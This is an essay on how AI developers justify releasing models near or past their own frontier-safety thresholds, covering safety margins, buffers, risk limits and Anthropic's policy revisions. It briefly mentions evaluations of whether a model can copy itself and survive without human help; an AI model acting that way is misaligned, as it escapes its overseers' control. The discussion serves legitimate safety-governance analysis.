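# How AI developers justify deploying models that exceed their own safety thresholds

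## What the thresholds are and what it means to exceed one

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out which abilities would make a future model dangerous and what the company will do if a model develops them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable current general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The main large-scale dangers are help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks on critical systems, and the automation of AI research. Most frameworks use a threshold to mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous. Several companies have released models that had reached, or might have reached, one of their own thresholds, and have explained why they thought this was acceptable. One explanation is that the threshold includes a safety margin, so a model can exceed it and still be some way from doing serious harm.

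### How a framework works

The core of a framework is a conditional promise, called an if-then commitment. In one example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the developer promises to add stronger security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

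The developer first tests the model and compares the result with a capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which its framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. If the model reaches that level, the developer must put the required safeguards in place. Some protect the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief could copy and use to run the model elsewhere), while others keep customers from misusing the model. Finally, someone with authority in the company decides whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model or continue training it.

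That decision involves a second threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes two kinds, applied in sequence. A model exceeds an "enabling capability threshold" if it could do extreme harm when released without extra protection. An "acceptable deployment threshold" then determines whether the developer may release the model with that protection. This second threshold concerns residual risk, the risk that remains after the developer accounts for its safeguards, so a model with the dangerous ability can still qualify for release.

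According to the Forum, the advantage of the if-then form is that a company doesn't have to adopt heavy safeguards before any model poses the danger they address, but already has them planned when one does. This works only if the tests are accurate, which depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out the most a model can do. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, so the model can exceed a threshold without triggering the safeguards.

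### Where the frameworks came from

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September, and OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

In the same month, the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to publish frameworks of this sort. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promises to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It will develop or deploy a model that meets or exceeds those thresholds only if it judges that the residual risk would stay below them.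 If no mitigation can achieve that, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies may define their thresholds by a model's abilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies may change their approach later if they explain the change publicly.

According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations also agreed in Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds.

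Four more companies joined the commitments later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that six other signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not. IBM and Samsung had published documents of a different kind.

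The twelve safety policies share a name but differ in content. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them and conditions for halting deployment in nine, though not the same nine. Eight had conditions for halting development. Only seven stated an intention to elicit a model's full abilities during testing, even though the other elements depend on it.

If-then commitments have stayed in use even as the models have changed. In a November 2026 essay, reported in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI proposed a shared industry standard under which developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. Such commitments have also begun to enter law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and OpenAI (2026) now keeps a separate document for these legal duties alongside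 its Preparedness Framework.

### Thresholds, limits and margins

Suppose a company fears that its model could help an untrained person make a known pathogen. Its biologists write 100 laboratory troubleshooting problems and estimate that a model able to solve 80 of them would let a novice make the pathogen when he otherwise could not.

The company expects serious harm at 80, but it sets its capability threshold at 60, where its framework starts to require stronger safeguards. The 20 points in between are a safety margin, which Anthropic's early policy called a "safety buffer." The company also sets an alert threshold at a test result of 45, so that it has time to run better tests and prepare its safeguards when a model is getting close to the capability threshold. In 2025, for example, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed its "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks,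 as Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* recounts.

Capability thresholds should be based on a risk limit, which is a level of expected harm that the company will not exceed, whatever the model's abilities. For example, a company might require that the chance of the model contributing to an attack with more than a thousand deaths stay below one in a hundred thousand per year. A risk limit is more principled than a capability threshold because people care about harm, and a test score is only a sign of it. But nobody can measure the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic the way they can score a test. A sensible compromise is to use the risk limit to set the capability threshold, and then use the threshold for day-to-day decisions. Few companies have published the first step. Bengio and colleagues note that frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits that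 are usual in aviation and nuclear power.

"Margin" can also refer to more than one distance. A company whose model has scored 50 has passed the alert threshold but has not reached the line at which it promised to act, so it can say with little controversy that it still has margin. A company whose model has scored 63 can say the same, but it is now using up the 20 points meant to cover what it does not know. Bengio and colleagues report that the buffers between tests and thresholds vary between frameworks, so "we still have margin" is not equally reassuring from every company.

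Real thresholds are also usually less clear-cut than the one in the example. xAI and Magic rely on benchmark scores, but most companies describe their thresholds in words, such as the ability to give "meaningful" or "significant" help to a person with a basic scientific education. Anyone can check that 63 is less than 80, but it takes judgement to decide how far "meaningful help" is from a catastrophe. In most cases, the company that wants to release the model makes that judgement.

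### Crossing, unresolved crossing and breach

The claim that a model "exceeds" a threshold can mean three things, some much more blameworthy than others.

A crossing happens when the company judges that its model is at or above the threshold. In the example, the model scores 63. The company has done nothing wrong at this point, because it wrote its framework for this situation. If it now installs the safeguards that the framework requires, finds the residual risk acceptable and releases the model, it has kept its commitments. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released the model to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026 with a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. On the facts given there, the release was a crossing of this kind. Calling it a crossing does not settle whether the safeguards were sufficient.

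A crossing is unresolved when the company cannot rule out that the model is at or above the threshold. Say the model scores 55, but the testers had only two weeks and suspect that a patient user with better tools could get it to 62. This became common in 2025, when several developers announced either that new models had set off early warnings or that further testing might show a crossing. Bengio and colleagues report that these developers applied heightened safeguards as a precaution. More testing can settle the matter. OpenAI first said that its model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. After further evaluations, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that it did.

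A company commits a breach when it goes ahead without doing what its framework required at that threshold. An example would be selling the 63-point model with last year's filters. The 55-point model could also involve a breach if the framework required the company to treat doubtful cases as crossings and the company did not. Of the three, only a breach breaks the developer's own rule. A breach may cause no harm, either through luck or because the rule was stricter than necessary, and a company that follows a weak framework to the letter can still release a dangerous model.

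Ordinary usage blurs the distinction. The Seoul commitments and the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) both use "breached" even when a model merely reaches a threshold. The experts surveyed did not agree on what measures companies should take next. A headline that uses the word could mean that the company lacked a safeguard it had promised, or only that it had a very capable model.

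Outsiders may find it hard to establish that a company has breached its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve frameworks, found commitments so vague that it was difficult to determine whether companies had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would have scored only 54%, three times the median score. A forum critique of OpenAI's 2025 revision, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, similarly complains that the sections on safeguards generally do not specify the level of assurance that safeguards must reach. If a framework requires "sufficient" protection and the company itself decides what is sufficient, little could count as a clear violation. There are also no standardised external audits. The small number of proven breaches is therefore weak evidence that companies have complied.

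### Six reasons for going ahead

Developers who release a model at or near a threshold give six kinds of reasons. The examples below apply each kind to the invented model with 63 points.

1. Margin remains. The model is past 60, but serious harm begins at around 80.
2. Safeguards offset the danger. The model has the ability, but filters, monitoring and checks on customers keep people from using it for harm.
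3. The threshold does not apply to this model, or its wording is unclear. The company wrote the rule for general assistants and this is a specialised tool, or nobody ever settled what "meaningful help" was.
4. Other models already pose the risk. A rival's model scores 65 and anyone can download it, so holding this one back would protect nobody.
5. The benefits outweigh the risk. The same skill in the laboratory speeds up work on vaccines.
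6. The company has revised the threshold. It now thinks that 60 was too cautious and has moved the line to 70.

Some justifications for deploying a model that exceeds a threshold are more suspicious than others. A developer that cites its safeguards is using the framework as intended, so the question is whether the safeguards work. A developer that cites unclear wording may be honest, given how the frameworks are written, but it also wrote the text and benefits from the ambiguity.

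The appeal to other models rests on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what existing models and tools already pose. All six companies whose frameworks the Frontier Model Forum surveyed had some provision for it. The argument is fair, because a fixed standard could hold back a careful developer while careless ones carry on. The Forum also identifies the weakness of this argument, which it calls "risk creep". If each new model scores just two points more than the best one already available, no single release looks important, but ten releases after the model with 63 points, the public has one with 83.

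The Forum, an industry body, says developers can be open about how they weigh risks against benefits, but that deciding which trade-offs are acceptable ultimately requires public discussion and suitable institutions. A member company that decides for itself that the benefits justify the risks is therefore claiming somewhat more authority than the Forum's position supports.

Revising a threshold is the hardest response to judge from outside. Companies learn, and the Seoul commitments let them change their approach if they give their reasons. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, four of them dated between February and May 2026. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework now that models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging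 Face* (2026). It announced stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards at the same time, so the rewrite won't necessarily loosen the framework. A company that raises a threshold from 60 to 70 before testing a model has changed its mind about the danger, but if it does so after the model scores 63, outsiders can't easily tell whether it was responding to new evidence or just wanted to release the model.

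The claim that margin remains deserves the closest attention because a company making it accepts that the threshold applies and that its model exceeds it. The company does not appeal to rivals or vaccines, and argues only that the threshold was set well below the point of danger. This may be true, since a margin is meant to leave that distance. But the company in the example left a margin of 20 points because its biologists were unsure of the estimate of 80, and once it uses some of that margin, it is relying on the estimate it did not trust. Companies often give other reasons as well, especially their safeguards, and then it can be difficult to tell how much of the case for release depends on the margin.

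## When a safety margin can justify crossing a threshold, in theory

Engineers face the same problem when someone wants to put more weight on a bridge than its designers allowed for. They have precise terms for it, and many of those terms also apply to AI.

The safety-margin argument matters most when a safeguard is missing, late or doubtful. A company that goes ahead without a required safeguard commits a breach, even if it is right that the danger is still far off. The rest of this section is about whether the company is right about the danger.

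### The factor of safety

Suppose a crane hook breaks at 10 tonnes, and the heaviest load anyone will hang from it is 5 tonnes. Its factor of safety is its capacity (10 tonnes) divided by its load (5 tonnes), which is 2. Its margin is capacity minus load, which is 5 tonnes. The engineering text *Stress, Strength and Safety* explains that a part with a factor of 1 is on the point of failure. A part with a factor below 1 has failed.

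The right size for a safety factor depends on how much the engineer doesn't know, so a part with a bigger factor isn't always safer. If the hooks come from a careless foundry and some of them break at 4 tonnes, a factor of 2 is too small. A factor of 1.5 might be plenty for hooks that all break within a few kilograms of 10 tonnes.

In *Safe Design* (2006), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson divides this ignorance into five sources of failure that a safety factor should cover: higher loads than expected, worse materials than expected, a faulty theory of how the part fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can often put probabilities on the first two by testing many samples of steel. The other three are mistakes in the engineers' own understanding, and a calculation can't easily correct for the chance that it is itself wrong. *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*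 (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) therefore concludes that engineers need both probabilities, to set priorities and compare safety measures, and safety factors, to deal with dangers that have no meaningful probability.

Toxicologists use safety factors in a similar way. In 1954 two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration proposed dividing the highest dose that did no harm to laboratory animals by 100 to get an acceptable daily intake for people. According to Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*, toxicologists now usually explain the 100 as a factor of 10 for differences between animals and humans, multiplied by another 10 for differences among humans.

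A capability threshold is more like these exposure limits than like a hook. *Safety Factors and Exposure Limits* (Hansson, 2010) defines a safety factor as the largest burden not believed to cause damage, divided by the largest burden allowed. If a company believes that serious harm starts at a score of 100 and sets its threshold at 70, the factor is about 1.4. But that ratio means little, because a test score has no natural zero and a model that scores 100 isn't 1.4 times as dangerous as one that scores 70. It is better to describe the margin as 30 points.

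### What a margin has to cover in AI

In AI, the load is the model's ability, and the capacity is how much ability the world can absorb before serious harm becomes likely. A margin between the two serves at least four purposes.

The margin covers test error. The model from the earlier example, which solved 63 of 100 laboratory problems, might have solved 58 or 68 of another 100 problems of the same difficulty. This variation alone gives a standard error of about 5 points.

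The safety margin also covers weak elicitation, which is more troublesome because it only lowers scores. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) points out that tests give examples of what a model can do without putting an upper bound on it.

A model can also become more capable months after release, as users and developers find better prompts, connect it to tools and train it further. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites estimates that a single technique of this kind usually improves performance as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would.

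Finally, a margin gives AI developers time to respond. Training continues while their colleagues run tests and build safeguards, so a model can become more capable in the meantime, whereas a bridge doesn't get heavier while engineers inspect it.

All four jobs concern the load, but the capacity is uncertain too. Biologists may be wrong about how much help a novice needs, and there may be a route to harm that nobody has thought to test.

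### How the danger grows as a company uses its margin

Take the company that expects serious harm at a true score of 100 and sets its threshold at 70. Models can score above 100. The company can't observe a model's true score, so it assumes that the true score follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the measured one, with a standard deviation of 15. This means the true score lies within 15 points of the measured score about two-thirds of the time.

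A model with a measured score of 70 is 30 points, or two standard deviations, below the point of harm at 100, and the chance that it is really past that point is about 2%. The table gives the same calculation for higher scores. The third column shows the chance that at least one of ten models released at that score is past 100, which is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, where p is the chance for one model. The last column shows the result if weak elicitation makes every test read 10 points too low.

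| Measured score | Chance of being past 100 | At least one in ten independent releases | Chance for one model if tests read 10 points low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2% | 21% | 9% |
| 80 | 9% | 62% | 25% |
| 90 | 25% | 95% | 50% |

The likelihood of the bad outcome grows much faster than the score. Releasing a model that scores 80 uses a third of the company's margin but makes the bad outcome four times as likely. Releasing one that scores 90 uses two-thirds of the margin and makes the bad outcome eleven times as likely.

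The figures for ten releases assume that the errors are independent, but they probably aren't, because a company tends to use the same tests, testers and biologists' estimate for all its models. If the errors were perfectly correlated, ten models measured at 80 would either all be past 100 or all be below it. The chance of at least one dangerous release would then be 9% instead of 62%, but in that 9% of cases all ten would be dangerous. The expected number of dangerous releases is about 0.9 in ten either way. However, if the errors are shared and a dangerous model would soon cause visible harm, nine harmless releases are some evidence that the tenth is safe, whereas they are no evidence if the errors are independent.

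The bell curve is also an assumption, and it matters more when the margin is wide. Hansson notes that engineers often have too little data to choose between probability distributions that look alike in the middle but differ greatly at the extremes. Suppose the company instead set its threshold at 40, four standard deviations below the point of harm. The bell curve gives a chance of 3 in 100,000 that a model measured at 40 is actually past 100. A distribution with the same standard deviation but fatter tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) gives about 3 in 1,000, a hundred times as much. So a company should be wary of quoting a tiny probability just because its margin is wide.

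### How long a margin lasts

Some margins are better expressed in effective compute. Developers can improve a model by using more compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training it, or by using compute more efficiently, through better algorithms and data. Effective compute combines the two, and Epoch AI defines it as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a company uses five times as much compute as last year, and its new methods need only a third as much compute to produce the same ability, its effective compute has increased 15-fold.

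In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) aimed for a buffer of 6x effective compute, with tests after every 4x increase. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, a 6x buffer lasts ln 6 / ln g years, which is about 8 months at 15x growth a year and about 6 months at 30x.

Both rates are plausible. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. Estimates of efficiency gains vary far more. One study that Epoch AI lists found gains of 3x a year, which gives the 15x case. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6x, which gives the 30x case, but its results ranged from 1x to 50x across model families. Epoch AI's best guess is around 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x.

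The length of the buffer varies much less than these estimates do, because the formula uses logarithms. The buffer lasts about 9 months if efficiency doubles each year, and about 4 months if it improves 50x a year. Few companies could design, build and test new safeguards in 4 months, and 9 would be tight, so on any of these estimates the buffer only helps a company that started work on them before it reached the threshold.

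Multiplying the two growth rates is only an approximation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that 88% of the efficiency gains it studied, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from changes whose benefits depend on the amount of compute. A company that stopped adding compute would therefore lose much of its growth in efficiency as well. Progress is also less steady than an annual average suggests. If a company's next model uses ten times the effective compute of its last, a single training run can use up a 6x buffer unless the company stops to test partway through.

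### When "we still have margin" is a sound argument

In the example with scores, the chance of harm depends only on z = (H − m) / σ, where H is the score at which harm begins, m is the measured score and σ is the standard deviation. The company chose a threshold of 70 because that made z equal to 2. A model with a higher m is just as safe only if H has gone up or σ has come down. The argument therefore has four conditions: the company quantified the margin beforehand, new evidence has since shrunk the uncertainty the margin covered, the company hasn't already used the same margin for something else, and it can say how far past the threshold the model might be.

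A company that never wrote down H and σ can't show that it has any margin left. It can still call its threshold "conservative", but it could say that about any threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) makes a similar point about risk limits, which it calls risk thresholds. Companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and setting a limit in advance makes this harder. The paper adds that such a limit also gives companies a reason to produce lower risk estimates, so it helps if the company publishes the estimate before anyone knows how the next model will score.

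New evidence can justify accepting a higher score. If better testing cuts the standard deviation from 15 to 10, a model that scores 80 has the same 2% chance of truly being past 100 as a model that scored 70 had before. Nuclear regulators accept similar reasoning when they let a plant run at higher power because it has better instruments. But the evidence has to reduce the uncertainty that made the margin necessary. Suppose sampling error contributes a standard deviation of 5 and everything else, mostly doubts about elicitation, contributes about 14. If these errors are independent, the total is the square root of the sum of their squares, or roughly 15. If the company adds thousands of questions and eliminates the sampling error entirely, the standard deviation falls only to 14, and the threshold can rise by about two points.

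Evidence can also show that a larger margin is needed. In *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, Clausen and Cantwell respond to the view that toxicologists may use a smaller factor as uncertainty falls. They point out that research might reduce uncertainty by showing that humans are much more sensitive to a substance than rats are, which would call for a factor above the usual 10. Similarly, if better testing of an AI model cuts the standard deviation to 10 but also reveals that scores have been 10 points too low, the two effects cancel out and the threshold should stay at 70.

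Double counting is easy to miss because each use of the margin can look reasonable on its own. Hansson explains that a safety factor typically protects against one type of failure, so engineers may require one factor against bending and another against metal fatigue. An AI company might excuse two weeks of hurried testing by saying its threshold leaves 30 points for testing errors, and then excuse a score of 80 by saying 20 points remain. It has used the same points to cover both its poor measurement and the model's extra ability. The 6x buffer has this problem built in. If a model falls just short of the warning level at one test and the next test comes after a 4x increase, only 1.5x of the buffer remains. At 15x growth a year, that lasts less than two months, and it still has to cover weak elicitation and later improvements.

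Companies can also double count margin and safeguards. Hansson gives the example of the *Titanic*, whose builders treated its watertight compartments as a reason to carry lifeboats for only about half the people on board. An AI company makes the same mistake if it accepts weaker filters because the model is still short of serious danger, and later accepts a more capable model because the filters are in place.

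The last condition is currently the hardest to meet. To say that 20 points remain, a company needs an upper bound on the model's ability, and as Anderson-Samways and colleagues observe, tests don't provide one. Anthropic conceded the same in 2023. A company can still limit the excess in other ways, such as by giving access only to a small group of customers, repeating the tests every month, and committing to withdraw the model if it reaches a stated score. None of this works for a model whose weights anyone can download, since the company can't take the weights back when somebody finds a way to add another 20 points.

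### Why a company might be right to use its margin

A threshold that is too low can delay a model that would speed up vaccine research, and it takes up time that safety staff could spend on a more serious danger. Hansson compares this with trees, which need spare strength to survive storms but lose the competition for light if they grow trunks that are too thick. A company that set its threshold in 2023, before anyone had seen the models in question, may well have misjudged the balance.

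There is also good reason to suspect that many thresholds are stricter than they need to be. Engineers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) look for what they call hidden safety in building codes. TUM's *Structural design code of the 21th century* explains that codes use simple models, and that code writers often choose simplifications that make buildings stronger. The same could happen in AI if the biologists round down their estimate of where harm begins and the managers add a margin without knowing this. If harm begins at 120, a model measured at 80 has a 0.4% chance of being past that point, compared with the 9% that the company calculated.

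Koessler and colleagues identify another source of excess caution. When companies set capability thresholds, they seem to focus on whether a model could cause large-scale harm and neglect how likely that harm is. A model past 100 does no damage if nobody with bad intentions gets access to it, or if society's defences have improved. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance per year that someone would use such a model to kill a thousand people. The 9% then becomes a yearly risk of about 9 in 10,000.

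This is a fair correction, but it doesn't automatically favour release. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cite a survey of other industries, where the maximum tolerated frequency of accidents killing at least a thousand people ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion per year. The model at 80 exceeds even the most lenient of these limits ninefold, and a model at 70 would exceed it twofold. The 1 in 100 figure is invented, and a lower one would change the result. A company making this argument should state its own figure.

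### Why the margin may never have been spare

The main objection is that the margin is part of the safety standard. The company in the example decided to accept a 2% chance of being past 100, and given how poorly it could measure, this required a threshold of 70. Clausen and Cantwell describe a similar view in structural engineering, where a building that exactly meets the required safety factors is "just sufficiently safe". If the owner adds another floor because the calculations leave a margin, the building is no longer sufficiently safe, even though it will probably stand.

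The mistake is hard to notice because the structure will probably stand. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* observes that since most structures never collapse, engineers generally don't know how much reserve strength those structures have. If a company releases ten models at a measured 80, there is a 38% chance that none of them is past 100, assuming the errors are independent. If none is, the company could cite its clean record in favour of an eleventh release, which would be exactly as risky as the first. Before *Challenger*, NASA had flown the Space Shuttle many times with damaged O-ring seals, and had interpreted the part of the seal that survived as a safety factor.

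Better arithmetic cannot fully answer this objection either, because part of the margin exists in case the arithmetic is wrong. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing design for an unsinkable ship, and an analyst who shows that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they are expected to save. He thinks a good engineer should still install the lifeboats, because the calculation might contain a mistake, and if it does, everyone on board could die.

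In practice, whether the objection succeeds depends largely on whether the company has learned anything since it set the threshold. If it hasn't, the objection succeeds, because the only change is that the company now has a model it wants to release. A company that has learned something can publish its new estimate and raise the threshold to 80 for every later model, which is more honest than keeping a threshold of 70 and treating it as 80 when convenient. It should also be willing to lower the threshold to 60 when the evidence supports doing so.

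## What the developers' frameworks say about margins and crossings

A company that claims it still has a safety margin should be able to point to a document, written before the tests, that states the margin's size and purpose. Anthropic's policy is the best place to look for one, because the company put a number on its margin in 2023 and has since kept a public log of its revisions to the policy, usually with reasons.

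### Anthropic's buffer of 2023

In version 1.0, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2 at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but posed no real risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. The definition had some headroom, because a model also counted as ASL-3 if extra work could bring it to that level for less than 1% of its training cost.

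The 6x buffer was in addition to this. Anthropic explained that developers train models in large steps and that serious tests are slow, so a company can overshoot a threshold it meant to stop short of. It therefore designed its tests to trigger slightly below the level of ability that worried it. If the scheme worked, Anthropic would train a model that just passed the test for the next level but was still slightly below that point, then pause training and deployment until the safeguards for the next level were ready.

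The buffer was meant to make stopping safe. Anthropic expected to enter it and promised to stop once inside. A developer that releases a model without the required safeguards because it is still inside such a buffer is using the buffer for a different purpose.

Version 1.0 also allowed for thresholds that were too cautious. If a test triggered and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to pause training and find out whether the test had left a buffer of more than 6x. If it had, and the model wasn't close to the next level, the company could design new tests, but it had to amend the policy with its board's approval before resuming training. This is an honest way to use spare margin because the company has to stop first and put its new estimate in writing.

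In one case, the buffer did count in favour of keeping a model in use. If Anthropic discovered that it had under-elicited a model it was already selling, and that the model could pass the tests after all, it would stop offering the model to new customers and look for serious risks among existing ones. But it wrote that, given the buffer, withdrawing the model "should not be necessary in the majority of deployment cases".

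That is reasonable if the mistake is small. But a company in this position has just learned that its test results were too low, and growth between tests may already have used up much of the 6x buffer. Anthropic promised to assess the risks, but not to work out how much of the buffer was left.

### How the number disappeared

Anthropic replaced this scheme with version 2.0 in October 2024. At the same time, it published a review of its first year under the policy and admitted that it had sometimes fallen short of the policy's letter. It had finished its latest tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one area of risk, it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the 6x buffer and had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions" instead.

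These were minor breaches, and Anthropic reported them itself. It judged that they posed minimal risk because abilities were improving smoothly as models grew. That judgment may well be right, but for about a year, readers of the policy would have believed in a 6x margin that nobody had properly measured in one area.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's framework dropped the 6x figure. Anthropic wrote that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer" it should require. That uncertainty is a good reason to distrust a figure of exactly 6x but a poor reason to have no minimum, since a company whose measurements are less reliable needs a larger buffer.

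Anthropic also extended the longest interval between full tests from three months to six, but kept the rule that a 4x increase in effective compute requires a new test. It said the shorter interval had led its teams to test often when they should have been improving their methods. The late tests partly support this, because Anthropic said the three extra days had allowed better elicitation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, 2025) informally estimates that techniques applied after training produce gains of 3x a year, which allows a rough estimate of the longer interval's effect. The gains come to about 1.3x in three months and 1.7x in six. In the worst case, a new model falls just short of the 4x trigger when almost a full interval of these gains has also accumulated. The untested increase could then reach about 5.3x under the old three-month rule, which just fits within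 a 6x buffer, and about 6.9x under the new six-month rule, which exceeds it. Neither figure leaves much room for errors in the tests themselves.

### "Sufficiently far" from the threshold

Versions 2.0 to 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to show that a model was "sufficiently far" below each threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed. For unresolved crossings, this rule was stricter than a numerical buffer, because a company couldn't satisfy it by running weak tests and finding nothing.

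To show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the company needed a convincing account of how people might misuse it and strong test evidence that it lacked the skills such misuse would require. The company had to test versions without safety training, since a thief could remove that training, and give its researchers enough resources to imitate a realistic attacker. It also made informal forecasts of how much the results would improve before the next round of tests. The model had to be unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements".

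Anthropic said that it included headroom for customers who might fine-tune a model and for thieves who might improve a stolen one, and that these effects were very difficult to estimate. A margin still existed, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, judged whether it was sufficient. Without a fixed figure, two reasonable people could read the same test results and disagree about whether the model was far enough from the threshold.

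In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to replace a deployed model with a less capable one if it could neither install the required safeguards nor find an interim measure that gave the same assurance. It expected that this would "rarely be necessary", because interim protections were available. In 2023, it had reached nearly the same conclusion about withdrawing models, but because of the buffer.

Anthropic also raised one threshold. In 2023, a model could reach ASL-3 based on its performance on tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and survive on its own. From October 2024, these tasks served only as a checkpoint that triggered further tests and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic said it had chosen the original level before it understood the danger well, and now believed these abilities did not require ASL-3 protection.

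### What version 3 put in its place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect as version 3.0 on 24 February, has neither a numerical buffer nor the rule about being sufficiently far from a threshold. It still lists capability thresholds, and for each one it gives two sets of measures: those Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do, and those it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep the risk low. The company says it can't commit to the second set on its own.

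The difference matters most for the highest threshold, which concerns models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan includes ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, and better testing of its safeguards. This work is worthwhile, but Anthropic could complete all of it and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

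Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of making the showing that earlier versions of its framework required. In the report, it must state whether it believes its models have crossed the thresholds, whether it meets the recommended standard, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Readers may therefore learn more about the danger than they did under the earlier versions. But if Anthropic reports that it falls short of the standard, it doesn't have to stop, except in certain situations that depend on its rivals.

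This makes it much harder for Anthropic to breach its policy by releasing a model. Version 2.2 prohibited going ahead past a threshold without the required safeguards. Under version 3, Anthropic can often say openly that a model is past a threshold and falls short of the industry standard without breaking its promises. It no longer needs to claim that margin remains in order to comply, although it may still use that claim to argue that the risk is acceptable.

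Anthropic still firmly commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. It also expects to meet its own recommendation to the industry for such models.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic gave three reasons: its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity", political interest in AI safety was weak, and a company acting alone might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the higher levels.

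Anthropic gives biology as an example of the ambiguity. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also cited the research organisation RAND on the limits of acting alone. RAND had described the strongest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

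Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to reach, but it said this would have undermined the intent of the policy. That counts in its favour, since quietly weakening the levels would have been harder for outsiders to notice.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these policies with METR in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's, wrote that the company's risk assessment under the old policy felt subject to distorting pressure. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and the old policy would then have called for protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting it about as severely, and he thought pausing unilaterally would be a mistake. Declaring a threshold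 crossed would therefore have brought duties the company could not meet, which created pressure to find that the capabilities were absent.

Karnofsky wanted the policy changed, so he had a reason to emphasise its faults. But admitting that its own rules put pressure on its findings doesn't flatter Anthropic, which makes the admission more credible. Although the admission doesn't show that any particular assessment was wrong, it does mean that outsiders should want to see the evidence when a company in this position reports that a model is still below a threshold.

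The account supports two opposite remedies. Karnofsky's is to remove the duty, so that staff can describe a model's abilities without halting development. The other is to keep the duty but give the decision about crossings to someone who wouldn't lose out if development stopped. Version 3 also moves slightly toward the second remedy by providing for outside review of Risk Reports. The review is mandatory only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information an outside researcher would need, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, requests one.

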